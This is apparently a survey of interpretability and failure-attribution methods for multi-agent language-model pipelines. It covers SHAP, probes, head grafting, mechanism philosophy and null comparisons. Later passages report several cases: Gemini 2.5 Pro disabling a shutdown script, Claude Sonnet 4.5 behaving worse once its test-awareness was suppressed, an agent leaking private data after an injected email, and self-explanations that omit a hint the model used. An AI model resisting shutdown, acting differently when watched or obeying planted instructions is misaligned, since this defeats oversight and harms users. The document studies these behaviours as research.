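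For the agent benchmarks, GPT-5 read each trace and judged whether the agent had broken each of six rules, such as keeping track of the current state or choosing the right tool. It didn't see whether the task had succeeded. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict success from these six yes/no ratings, and used SHAP to score how much each rating affected the predictions. They used LIME only for the job postings. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model around it.

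The SHAP scores therefore explain a small statistical model of the ratings, not the agent itself. The highest average scores were 0.47 for following the user's intent, 0.42 for tracking the state, and 0.42 for using tools correctly. These scores can't show where a particular run went wrong, because the six ratings contain no information about individual steps. We can't tell from this result whether rerunning the pipeline with an agent removed or a message changed would locate the fault.

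Chaduvula and colleagues recommend using rule-based readings of traces instead. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others.

These readings are easier to act on than six average scores. An engineer who reads that the agent forgot a customer's new flight date knows what to look for in the trace. But the percentages show only that the problem was associated with failure. Difficult tasks might make agents more likely both to lose track of the state and to fail for other reasons. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%), but it probably didn't help the agents succeed.

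The samples were also small. The main percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. On the second benchmark, wrong tool choices appeared only in failed runs, but there were only two successful runs for comparison. The researchers didn't check the readings against faults that people had located independently, so we don't know how accurately the readings identify the responsible step.

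### Inside an LLM judge

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked whether LLM judges fail to find mistakes, or find them but then give the wrong answer. They studied seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the Who&When failures.

They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations. The judge reads a failed run, and the researchers save its activations at the last token of each step. If x is one of these sets of activations after rescaling, the probe gives the step a score of

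s = w · x + b.

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that labelled mistakes score high and other steps score low. For a new run, the probe picks the step with the highest score. Zheng and colleagues trained separate probes at two places in every layer.

They then tried to bring this information into the judge's own answer, using a method they call grafting:

1. Use labelled runs to find "locator" heads, which are attention heads that usually attend most to the mistaken step when the model is about to answer.
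2. Find "writer" heads, whose outputs contribute most to the step number the model gives.
3. On a new run, let the locator heads vote for a step by how much attention they give it.
4. Change the activations of the writer heads so that they favour the number of the winning step.

Grafting needs labelled failures to choose the heads, but not to process a new run. The table shows the accuracy of finding the right step, averaged over the seven models. The first row uses the best of three prompting strategies for each model.

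| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| Grafting | 31.1% | 21.4% |
| Probe | 42.6% | 24.0% |

Grafting and probes both beat every prompting strategy at finding the faulty step, for all seven models and both sets of runs, but the gains varied widely. On the shorter runs, Qwen 7B's accuracy rose from 14.3% with the best prompt to 30.2% with grafting and 47.6% with a probe. On the longer runs, grafting raised it only from 7.1% to 10.7%. Grafting also made some models worse at naming the agent at fault, lowering Qwen 7B's accuracy on the longer runs from 64.3% to 32.1%.

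Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the probes and the answers a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. This may overstate what the judges know, because the probes learned from labelled failures and the prompted models didn't. A probe could do well partly by learning which agents usually make mistakes, or where in a run mistakes tend to occur. Comparing it with a classifier given only the agent's name and the step number would help measure this effect.

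Even if the activations contain the right step, the model may not normally use that information. The conditions for representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt require the information to be both present and used, but the probes test only whether it is readable. Grafting can improve the model's answers, but it does so by adding a connection between two groups of heads that wasn't part of the original mechanism. Still, the results suggest that better access to a small judge's activations could make the judge much more useful without the expense of a larger model.

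All of this concerns how the judge works. The activations come from a small model reading a record that other models, mostly GPT-4o, already produced. The same is true of the surprise and attention values in MASPrism. In the bridge pipeline, studying a judge might explain why it blamed the retriever for a wrong answer. To explain why the retriever chose a bad search query, a researcher would need the activations of the retriever's own model from when it processed the question.

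## Can a pipeline have a mechanism of its own?

According to an influential account in the philosophy of science, a pipeline can have a mechanism even if no one understands the networks its agents use. Component-level scores are part of the evidence for such a mechanism. They identify which parts affect the result but reveal little about how those parts work together.

### Parts, activities and organisation

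*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) examines explanations in neurobiology and molecular biology. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing conditions. For example, one neuron signals to another by releasing molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors and change the second neuron's voltage. The neurons, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The organisation includes where the entities are and the order in which they act.

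The definition includes activities because a list of parts doesn't explain how they produce a change. Machamer and colleagues point out that pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of the penicillin itself. They consider it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its entities, inputs, outputs and changes of state. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and a missing arrow is a gap in the explanation.

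The bridge pipeline fits this definition fairly well. Its entities are the three agents, and its activities are searching, drafting, checking and sending messages. The passages go to the writer and the checker, and the draft goes to the checker. The random choice of tokens doesn't stop the pipeline from being a mechanism, because the definition only requires a mechanism to work the same way most of the time. Machamer and colleagues limited their claims to biology, but suspected the account might also apply to cognitive and social mechanisms.

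### Mutual manipulability

Only some parts of a system belong to the mechanism for a particular behaviour. In 2007, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing what the part does changes what the whole does, and vice versa.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses the example of a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To test whether a sensory neuron is part of the mechanism, a researcher can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away. The researcher can also touch the worm's head and see whether the neuron fires.

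Critics objected that the second half of the test makes no sense as a causal claim. The neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversal, and a whole can't cause changes in its own parts. Craver and colleagues agree that it can't, so they restated the test in terms of how the process starts and ends:

1. **Block the part.** Start the process while preventing the part from acting. The end result should change or disappear.
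2. **Stimulate the part.** Make the part act directly. The end result should appear.
3. **Observe the part.** Start the process normally. The part should become active on the way to the end result.
4. **Match the activities.** The activity in the first two experiments should be of the same kind as in the third, and within a similar range.

A part that meets the conditions lies causally between the start and the end. The fourth condition excludes effects unrelated to the part's normal role. For example, touching the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster but can't kill it, so the condition excludes the effects of killing the neuron with extreme stimulation.

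Philosophers still disagree about the revised test. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) say it does not keep the spirit of the original, which aimed to explain how being part of a mechanism differs from being a cause. The disagreement matters less to an engineer, who can use the fact that an agent is a causal step between the question and the answer.

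### Testing the retriever

The table applies the revised test to the retriever in the bridge pipeline.

| Experiment | What the engineer does | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Removes the retriever and finds that the success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | Leave-one-out score |
| Stimulate | Replaces its passages with ones that give 1935 and checks whether the answer becomes "1935" | A new experiment |
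| Observe | Asks about another bridge and checks whether the query and the passages change | Ordinary traces |
| Match | Makes sure that the inserted passages resemble those the retriever normally finds | Comparison with ordinary traces |

Removing an agent supplies half of the test in Craver's original version, and the other half requires only reading some traces. An agent meets much of this standard, which philosophers developed for neuroscience, if it has a high removal score and its messages vary with the question. This strengthens the case for calling component-level attribution mechanistic.

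The matching condition also applies to pipelines. If an engineer replaced the retrieved passages with thousands of random words and the writer failed, the failure would show that the writer can't handle such text, but not what the retriever normally contributes.

A part can fail the test and still belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues give the example of a person's two kidneys, either of which can take over if a surgeon removes the other. Agents that duplicate one another have leave-one-out scores of zero for the same reason. Another example is the fixed piece of a bicycle frame that holds the axle between the pedals. The bicycle won't work without it, but pedaling doesn't activate it. Removing a system prompt may likewise ruin the answers, even though the prompt stays the same whatever the user asks.

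The writer and the checker may both use the same network. If so, the network would be one component that the pipeline uses twice, with a different prompt each time. Craver and colleagues allow a component to appear at several stages of a process, as the heart does in the circulation of blood.

### The missing arrows

Agent scores don't show which messages matter. In the bridge pipeline, the retriever's passages reach both the writer and the checker, but removing the retriever takes them away from both at once.

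Suppose there are two versions of the pipeline. In version A, the checker ignores the passages and relies on what its model learned in training. In version B, it compares the draft with the passages whenever it has them. Both versions have the same success rates for all eight combinations of agents, so every agent has the same leave-one-out score and the same Shapley value in both. The engineer now keeps all three agents but controls who receives the passages:

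| Who receives the passages | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer and checker | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Writer only | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Checker only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first and last rows match what the engineer already knew from running the pipeline with and without the retriever. The middle rows show that the passages help only through the writer in version A, but through either agent in version B. The engineer could save money in version A by no longer sending passages to the checker, but the same change in version B would lose 10 percentage points.

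Like path patching, this experiment changes what one later part receives and leaves the others alone, but it edits messages instead of activations. It doesn't require access to any network's internals, because the agents exchange only text. Earlier sections described two systems that only activation patching could tell apart on the inputs tested. Here, the difference is in the connections between agents, so anyone who can edit the messages can find it.

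Editing a message can also show what it does. If the engineer changes "1932" to "1935" in the writer's copy of the passage, the draft may change to "1935". The checker, which still has the original passage, may then change the date back. If both happen repeatedly, and a harmless rewording has no such effect, this is good evidence that the passage supplies the writer's date and that the checker compares the draft with its own copy, neither of which the engineer could learn from a score of 0.3 for the retriever.

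Scores also leave out the order of events. A Shapley calculation uses hypothetical orders of adding the agents, including some in which the checker joins before the writer. In an actual run, the checker can't act until there is a draft. An engineer can find the real order and the messages each agent receives in the code or the trace, but only an experiment can show which of those messages affect the result.

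Machamer and colleagues call an incomplete description of this kind a mechanism sketch. Their example is the biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where the cell assembled the protein, but not what put the amino acids in the right order. Agent scores combined with a trace are a similar sketch. They give the parts, their order and the size of some effects, and show where an engineer should look for the missing activities.

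### Causal graphs built from traces

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, try to fill in the arrows automatically. Their method, CHIEF, is a form of failure attribution that turns the trace of a failed run into a graph before looking for the mistake. A language model does the following:

1. Divide the run into subtasks, using worked examples of similar tasks as a guide.
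2. Summarise what each agent observed, thought, did and produced in each subtask.
3. Draw edges between subtasks, between agents and between individual steps. An edge between agents includes a possible error by the first and the problem it would cause for the second. An edge between steps records a piece of information that one step produced and another used, such as a distance of 30.
4. Write down what each subtask should have achieved, and work backwards to find subtasks, agents and steps that fell short.
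5. Decide which of these problems came from earlier ones, and discard any that the agents later corrected.

In the bridge pipeline, a graph like this could connect a wrong passage to the draft and the draft to the final answer. But the language model infers these edges from the text, and nobody reruns the pipeline to test them. CHIEF's "counterfactual attribution" is also a judgement about what would have happened, made without an experiment. The researchers acknowledge that the graph may contain "hallucinated edges" and that these could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

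The instructions for drawing the graph also restrict edges to those between consecutive subtasks or between agents within the same subtask. If CHIEF treated retrieving, drafting and checking as three subtasks, it couldn't draw an edge between agents from the retriever to the checker, but it could still record the connection as an edge between steps.

On the Who&When benchmark, CHIEF found the right agent in about 77% of failures and the right step in about 45% when it had the tasks' correct answers. CoLFA found the right agent less often and the right step slightly more often, though the two studies used different models. On the longer runs, giving the judge CHIEF's graph without the rest of the method raised step accuracy from 5% to 19% but lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. The full method reached 29% for steps and 78% for agents.

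These results show that the graph helps a judge agree with human annotators, who also worked from records without rerunning the pipeline. They don't show how many of the edges are real. Machamer and colleagues use a case from biology to warn that a plausible mechanism can be wrong. In 1954, James Watson suggested that amino acids might line up by fitting into holes of different shapes in RNA. This was easy to understand and fitted the evidence, but biologists later found that most of a cell's RNA was very similar in species with very different DNA, so the RNA was unlikely to have the different holes needed to make different proteins.

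Reruns may contain information that a single trace lacks. FAMAS, an earlier method, repeats a failed task many times and looks for statistical patterns across the runs. It found the right step in 41% of the longer Who&When runs, compared with CHIEF's 29%, but did much worse on the shorter ones and used six to eight times as many tokens. FAMAS relies on differences that arise between runs, so it doesn't test particular edges either.

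The test of the Semantic Shapley Value's links came closer, because the researchers deleted particular statements and reran the agent that had supposedly relied on them. One could test the edges in CHIEF's graphs the same way, starting with those that affect its diagnosis.

### Mechanisms at several levels

Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict mechanistic interpretability to models, so no account of a pipeline would qualify under their four-part definition. But they call this restriction "historically contingent". They accept that someone could give a causal-mechanistic account of a system, and they see an opportunity for a new field that does so, possibly building on mechanistic interpretability.

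They also doubt that explaining models is enough to explain systems. People usually interact with systems, and only systems act in the world. A feature inside a network might be little more than a pointer to a process elsewhere in the system. Groups of agents may have properties that are hard to understand by studying each agent separately, as with a flock of birds or a marketplace. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the name of a field. Someone can reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for networks and still accept that pipelines have mechanisms.

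Other philosophers deny that any one level is specially mechanistic. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be one step in an explanation of behaviour, and the opening and closing of ion channels can explain the firing. The lower level isn't more real, and the most useful level depends on what a researcher wants to do. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, similarly argues that practical interests determine where an explanation of a network should stop.

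On this view, "the writer drafts an answer" could be a step in the pipeline's mechanism, and a circuit in the writer's network could explain that step. The higher level also helps explain the lower one. Machamer and colleagues argue that biologists can't properly understand a sodium channel without knowing its role in sending signals between neurons. Likewise, someone who found a circuit that copies dates would understand it better if they knew that the pipeline supplied passages with conflicting dates.

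A defender of the stricter view could reply that the comparison with biology is too generous. Researchers stop explaining when they reach activities their field considers unproblematic. Molecular biologists can usually stop at chemical bonds because they know how bonds behave. Nobody understands a language model's drafting nearly as well, so an explanation that stops at drafting leaves out the most puzzling step.

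The reply is convincing if the goal is to predict how the writer will handle an unfamiliar conflict between passages. It is much less convincing if the goal is to decide where to send the passages, because we can decide that from the experiment with versions A and B, without a theory of how the writer drafts. A pipeline can therefore have a real mechanism that we understand well as an arrangement of agents, even if each agent remains largely a black box.

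### "Internal drivers"

The difference between levels is easy to lose when researchers describe their results. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the "internal drivers" of an agent's actions, including actions that didn't cause a failure. Their method divides the run into components, such as a user's message, a tool's output, a retrieved memory or a written thought. It then reveals the components to the model one at a time and measures how much each makes the final action more likely. If a is the action and C₁, C₂, … are the components in order, the score of component i is

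gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the writer gives "1932" a probability of 0.2 after reading only the question, 0.1 after the passage about construction and 0.9 after the passage about the opening. The two passages then get scores of −0.69 and 2.20. A Shapley value averages each passage's credit over all possible orders, and these scores are the credits for one of them, the order of the run. If both passages stated the year 1932, the first might raise the probability to 0.85 and the second to 0.9. The first would then score 1.45 and the second only 0.06, even if they contained the same information.

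Within the highest-scoring components, the method scores each sentence by adding two measures. One, a leave-one-out score, is how much less likely the action becomes without the sentence. The other compares the action's likelihood given only that sentence with its likelihood given the whole context so far.

In one case, an agent recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message from the user, who had ignored the agent's advice, bought an expensive laptop and used it to earn $800. In another case, the agent leaked private information after reading an email with a planted instruction, and the email scored highest.

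These drivers are in the trace, not in the network. The user wrote the message about the laptop and an attacker wrote the email, so both came from outside the agent. The method needs the model's probabilities but doesn't examine its activations. Qian and colleagues suggest that the agent may have generalised too much from one good purchase. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit an agent that had learned that this user likes expensive things.

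The evaluation used eight cases that the researchers had constructed. In 94% of trials, the default method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had picked, compared with 81% for leave-one-out scores and for *ContextCite*. This shows that the method usually finds the sentences people would expect, but the evaluation didn't test whether the network used them in the way people would expect.

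The scores have an advantage over CHIEF's edges as evidence about the pipeline, because they come from comparing the model's probabilities with and without a piece of text. They could help establish which earlier messages affect a particular action, provided someone also tests how those messages affect the steps in between.

### Reasoning without messages

Even a complete and well-tested map of the messages would miss any reasoning that the agents don't write down. Zhu and colleagues list opaque reasoning among the main risks of agentic systems, because how an agent breaks down goals, sets priorities and reaches decisions remains largely unobservable.

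This affects how much of the mechanism an engineer can examine without access to the network. One writer might note that the first passage gives the date construction started, note that the second gives the opening date, and then answer "1932". The engineer could edit either note and see whether the answer changes. If another writer answers "1932" immediately from the same passages, there are no notes to edit, and the engineer needs access to the network to find the steps between the passages and the answer.

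## Which tests must a score pass to support an explanation?

A score supports an explanation if the score would probably have differed had the explanation been wrong. Researchers haven't agreed on how to check this, even for explanations of networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how well they reproduce behaviour, and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations) by how much they change behaviour. The review warns that using incompatible measures favours persuasive explanations over faithful ones. It proposes judging all methods on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

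Other recent proposals overlap with this one. Together they suggest six tests:

1. Name the quantity that the score estimates, so that others can tell which claims it supports.
2. Predict the effects of changes that didn't go into the score, because a formula can fit the data behind it and be wrong about everything else.
3. Beat a null comparison, which applies the same analysis where the explanation can't be true. Some methods give impressive results even there.
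4. Rule out rival explanations that predict the same results.
5. Match the system's intermediate steps, if the explanation describes any.
6. Hold on new tasks, if anyone plans to use the explanation there.

Not every claim requires a score to pass all six tests. Someone who claims only that removing an agent lowers the success rate on a particular test set doesn't need to match intermediate steps or try new tasks.

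### Naming the quantity and predicting new changes

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state their estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. For the checker in the bridge pipeline, it could be the difference in success rates with and without the checker. The intervention class is the set of changes under consideration, such as sending the writer's draft straight to the user. The equivalence class contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well, here every account of the checker that predicts the same difference.

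Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat an explanation as a simple model that answers questions about a more complicated system. Researchers have to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and a measure of error. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over q of D(q(C), Sₑ(q)),

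where C is the system, q is a question about it, q(C) is the true answer, Sₑ(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the difference between them.

For example, suppose the questions are about the bridge pipeline's success rate with different combinations of agents. We can turn leave-one-out scores into predictions by starting from 0.8 and subtracting the score of each missing agent. The fitted formula from earlier instead starts from −0.1 and adds 0.15, 0.60 and 0.05 for the three agents. The table gives the average size of the errors in percentage points.

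| Combinations of agents | Leave-one-out scores | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents, or any two | 0 | 7.5 |
| One agent, or none | 20 | 7.5 |
| All eight combinations | 10 | 7.5 |

The leave-one-out scores are perfect in the first row because they were calculated from those four results. The second row is the real test, and the scores do badly there, even predicting a success rate of −0.4 for a pipeline with no agents. The formula was fitted to all eight results, so none of these figures tests it fairly. *ContextCite* passed a fairer test when its scores predicted the effects of new random removals. *AgentSHAP*'s main check was weaker because it used the same removals as the scores.

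An engineer who only wants to know which single agent to remove can ignore the second row. No score is best for a pipeline in general, so people need to choose the questions and the measure of error before they can objectively compare how well different scores answer those questions.

### Beating a null comparison

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

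Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model, using an untrained version with random weights. A probe could use its activations on 300 film-review sentences to tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

Their remedy is to apply the same method to many random networks and see whether the trained network does better. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

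p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network must therefore beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers tried this on three kinds of information:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing on 1,000 film-review sentences, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The advantage over random networks did grow in the later layers.
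- **Parts of speech.** Probes for nouns, verbs and so on beat the random networks only in the middle layers, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
- **Location.** Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The final layers beat networks that kept the trained representations of words but had random layers.

BERT may still have information about sentiment despite these results. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "terrible". The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training taught the network to work out sentiment. Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar", because a result can pass this test and still fit several explanations.

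A null comparison can also be too easy to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its own answer uses the information that led to the answer. The models saw multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often because of this sentence. Yet in three of the four models tested, the explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The models may have used the sentence when writing the explanation without mentioning it, or they may have made up a reason from the answer alone.

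In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that indicated which option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.95. Changing the activations along this direction had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole fitting procedure with the labels shuffled, so that the resulting direction couldn't represent the expert's choice. Changing the activations along it still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, which weakens the evidence that the model used the hint.

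Most of the effect therefore came from disturbing the network in a certain way, whatever the direction represented. Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting the effect minus that of the matched control:

specificity = Δ(real change) − Δ(control change).

A model that fails this test may still use the hint through activations that the experiment didn't change, so failure means the explanation is not established, rather than false. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control changes differed in size, which might explain the result. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the design in advance and analysed each set of test questions only once, because trying different methods until one works makes a null comparison much less convincing.

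Paraphrasing a prompt serves the same purpose for scores computed from text. For an agent, an engineer could compare the checker with a call to the same model that doesn't include instructions to check anything. If that call improves the answers just as much, the pipeline may benefit from a second attempt rather than from checking.

### Rival explanations that match the steps

An explanation that does better than a null comparison may still be one of several competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations in networks with only a few neurons. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

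An exhaustive search tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways that were consistent with their activations, for a total of about 45,500 interpretations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures for computing XOR:

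- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The procedures always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. For example, when both inputs are 1, "A OR B" is 1, but the second procedure's intermediate values are both 0. The researchers searched the network for groups of neurons that matched these steps and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. As in causal abstraction, a match was perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step.

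So matching intermediate steps didn't single out one explanation either. It rules out many explanations that match only the outputs, but this version of the test checked selected groups of neurons and didn't require the explanation to account for the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness is stricter because it covers the activations at every layer. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest requiring a reason for leaving parts out of an explanation. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because a rival with one extra neuron could still be the right one.

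The problem got worse in larger networks. As the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts of circuit interpretations are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that left out a large enough share of the network.

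They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The counts may exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Many of the circuits overlap, and two explanations count as different if they place the same procedure in different neurons. The networks were also tiny and had very simple tasks. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Language models perform far more tasks, but they are also far larger, which could increase the number of explanations, and nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

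Access to the network therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation will pass this test. But it can rule out some rival explanations that prompt-level scores can't, because those scores are implementation invariant, meaning they are the same for any two networks that produce the same outputs for all inputs.

Establishing the size of an effect is easier than explaining it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* observes that the effect of changing a particular component has a single correct value, but that a large effect doesn't show that the mechanism is located in that component. The same distinction applies to removing an agent.

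*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead proposes making models easier to explain by building attribution into their training. It argues that attributions computed after training don't identify what they are supposed to measure, because nothing in the training made them valid. This approach could help with future models, but engineers who use existing ones still have to test their explanations.

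### An audit of causal claims

Papers on mechanistic interpretability often leave out the assumptions that would rule out rival explanations. In activation patching, for example, researchers may have to assume that the patch didn't activate another pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for such assumptions in ten papers, including the study of GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing names.

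Lin and Liu argue that validation is not the same as identification. None of the ten papers they reviewed had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them partially. In their judgment, five papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three others did so with some caveats. The remaining two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, kept validation and identification separate.

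The audit is suggestive, but it can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person classified them all. A paper can also state its assumptions without giving them a separate section. Some of the classifications seem harsh. The GPT-2 paper's completeness test could have counted against its assumptions, and the circuit failed the hardest version of that test, yet the audit lists the paper as having no such test.

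Lin and Liu then had two people classify 30 papers, and again the coders credited no paper with a dedicated section. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract wouldn't normally show whether such a section exists. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

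Their recommendations are sensible even if these numbers are rough. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test those assumptions or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) automates part of this work for claims about circuits, using a language model to check whether an explanation gives evidence for each item on a list. This could catch missing tests, but a paper with weak evidence could still pass.

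### Useful explanations without a complete mechanism

A pragmatist could object that these tests demand too much. On this view, explanations are tools for prediction and control, so a score that reliably helps an engineer may be explanation enough. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team adopted a similar approach to its own research, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

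The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, whose objective results should indicate progress towards a more important goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the approach, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. When researchers used a steering vector to reduce its awareness of being tested, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. This was an important finding about the model, and it didn't require a full account of how the model recognised tests.

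Some of the team's best evidence came from changing prompts. While solving mathematics problems on a computer, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

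This is a good explanation of when the behaviour occurs. It passed a real test, because the researchers formed a hypothesis and then checked it with a new prompt. But the result doesn't show how the network weighed the two instructions. The result might also fit a model that has some tendency to resist shutdown, which a strong enough instruction overrides.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* defends such experiments more generally. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it holds that a record of the network's entire computation would be faithful but not useful. It also argues that researchers put too much emphasis on faithfulness, and points out that a language model needs a prompt and a method for choosing tokens to answer questions, and that people can evaluate this combination.

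The paper uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to compare what prompting and mechanistic interpretability can explain. Prompting is best at showing what a system does and why, mechanistic interpretability is best at showing how its parts carry this out, and both can help identify the procedure in between. For example, earlier researchers found that a model could handle ciphers that shift letters by 1, 3 or 13 places, which are common online, but did much worse with other shifts. This suggests that the model had learned particular ciphers from its training data and not a general procedure. Prompting can't easily reveal the exact procedure in cases like modular addition. Researchers found that a small network used trigonometry for modular addition by studying the network's internals.

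The pragmatic view is right about many everyday decisions. The score may be all an engineer needs to decide whether to keep the checker for the current tasks, provided they can measure the success rate again whenever the tasks change. Méloux and colleagues also take a pragmatic view in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where their tests are meant to make explanations more useful, not to find the one true account of a network.

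But success on one task doesn't show when a score will stop being useful. Joshi and colleagues reply to the DeepMind team that a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail on the real goal. They note that some changes to a model's knowledge disappear when someone paraphrases the question, and that probes can fail on new kinds of data. The DeepMind team found this too. It had predicted that probes based on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

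In version A of the bridge pipeline described earlier, the checker relies on what its model learned in training, while in version B it compares the draft with the retriever's passages. Removing the checker lowers performance by 10 points in both versions. If a company uses the pipeline for questions about its private documents, the checker in version A will probably stop helping, because the answers weren't in its model's training data. The checker in version B could still help. The company can't use the old score to predict whether its checker will help, but it can use an experiment that changes the checker's passages.

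The DeepMind team acknowledges this danger and recommends testing methods on different data. Its example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team also counts testing a new prediction as a proxy task, so the pragmatic approach, done carefully, includes several of the six tests. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much people need to understand before relying on a method where mistakes are serious.

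### Three claims about the checker

The tests require different evidence for different claims. Consider three:

- **The effect.** Removing the checker lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points on these tasks.
- **The role.** The checker works by catching the writer's errors.
- **The circuit.** The checker's network detects contradictions with a particular circuit, which the researcher names.

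| Test | Effect | Role | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the quantity | Difference in success rates with and without the checker | Shares of wrong drafts corrected and right drafts spoiled | Change in the probability of rejecting a draft when someone changes the circuit |
| Predict new changes | Remove the checker again in new runs | Insert errors into right drafts | Insert the circuit's "contradiction" signal when the draft is right |
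| Beat a null comparison | Normal variation between runs | Rewording drafts without adding errors | Random circuits of the same size, and circuits found with shuffled labels |
| Rule out rivals | Some other change made along with the removal, such as different formatting | The checker answers every question afresh and ignores the draft | Other circuits that pass the same tests |
| Match the steps | Not needed | Drafts and corrections in the traces | Activations in the checker's network |
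| Hold on new tasks | Not needed | Other kinds of questions and errors | Other kinds of contradictions |

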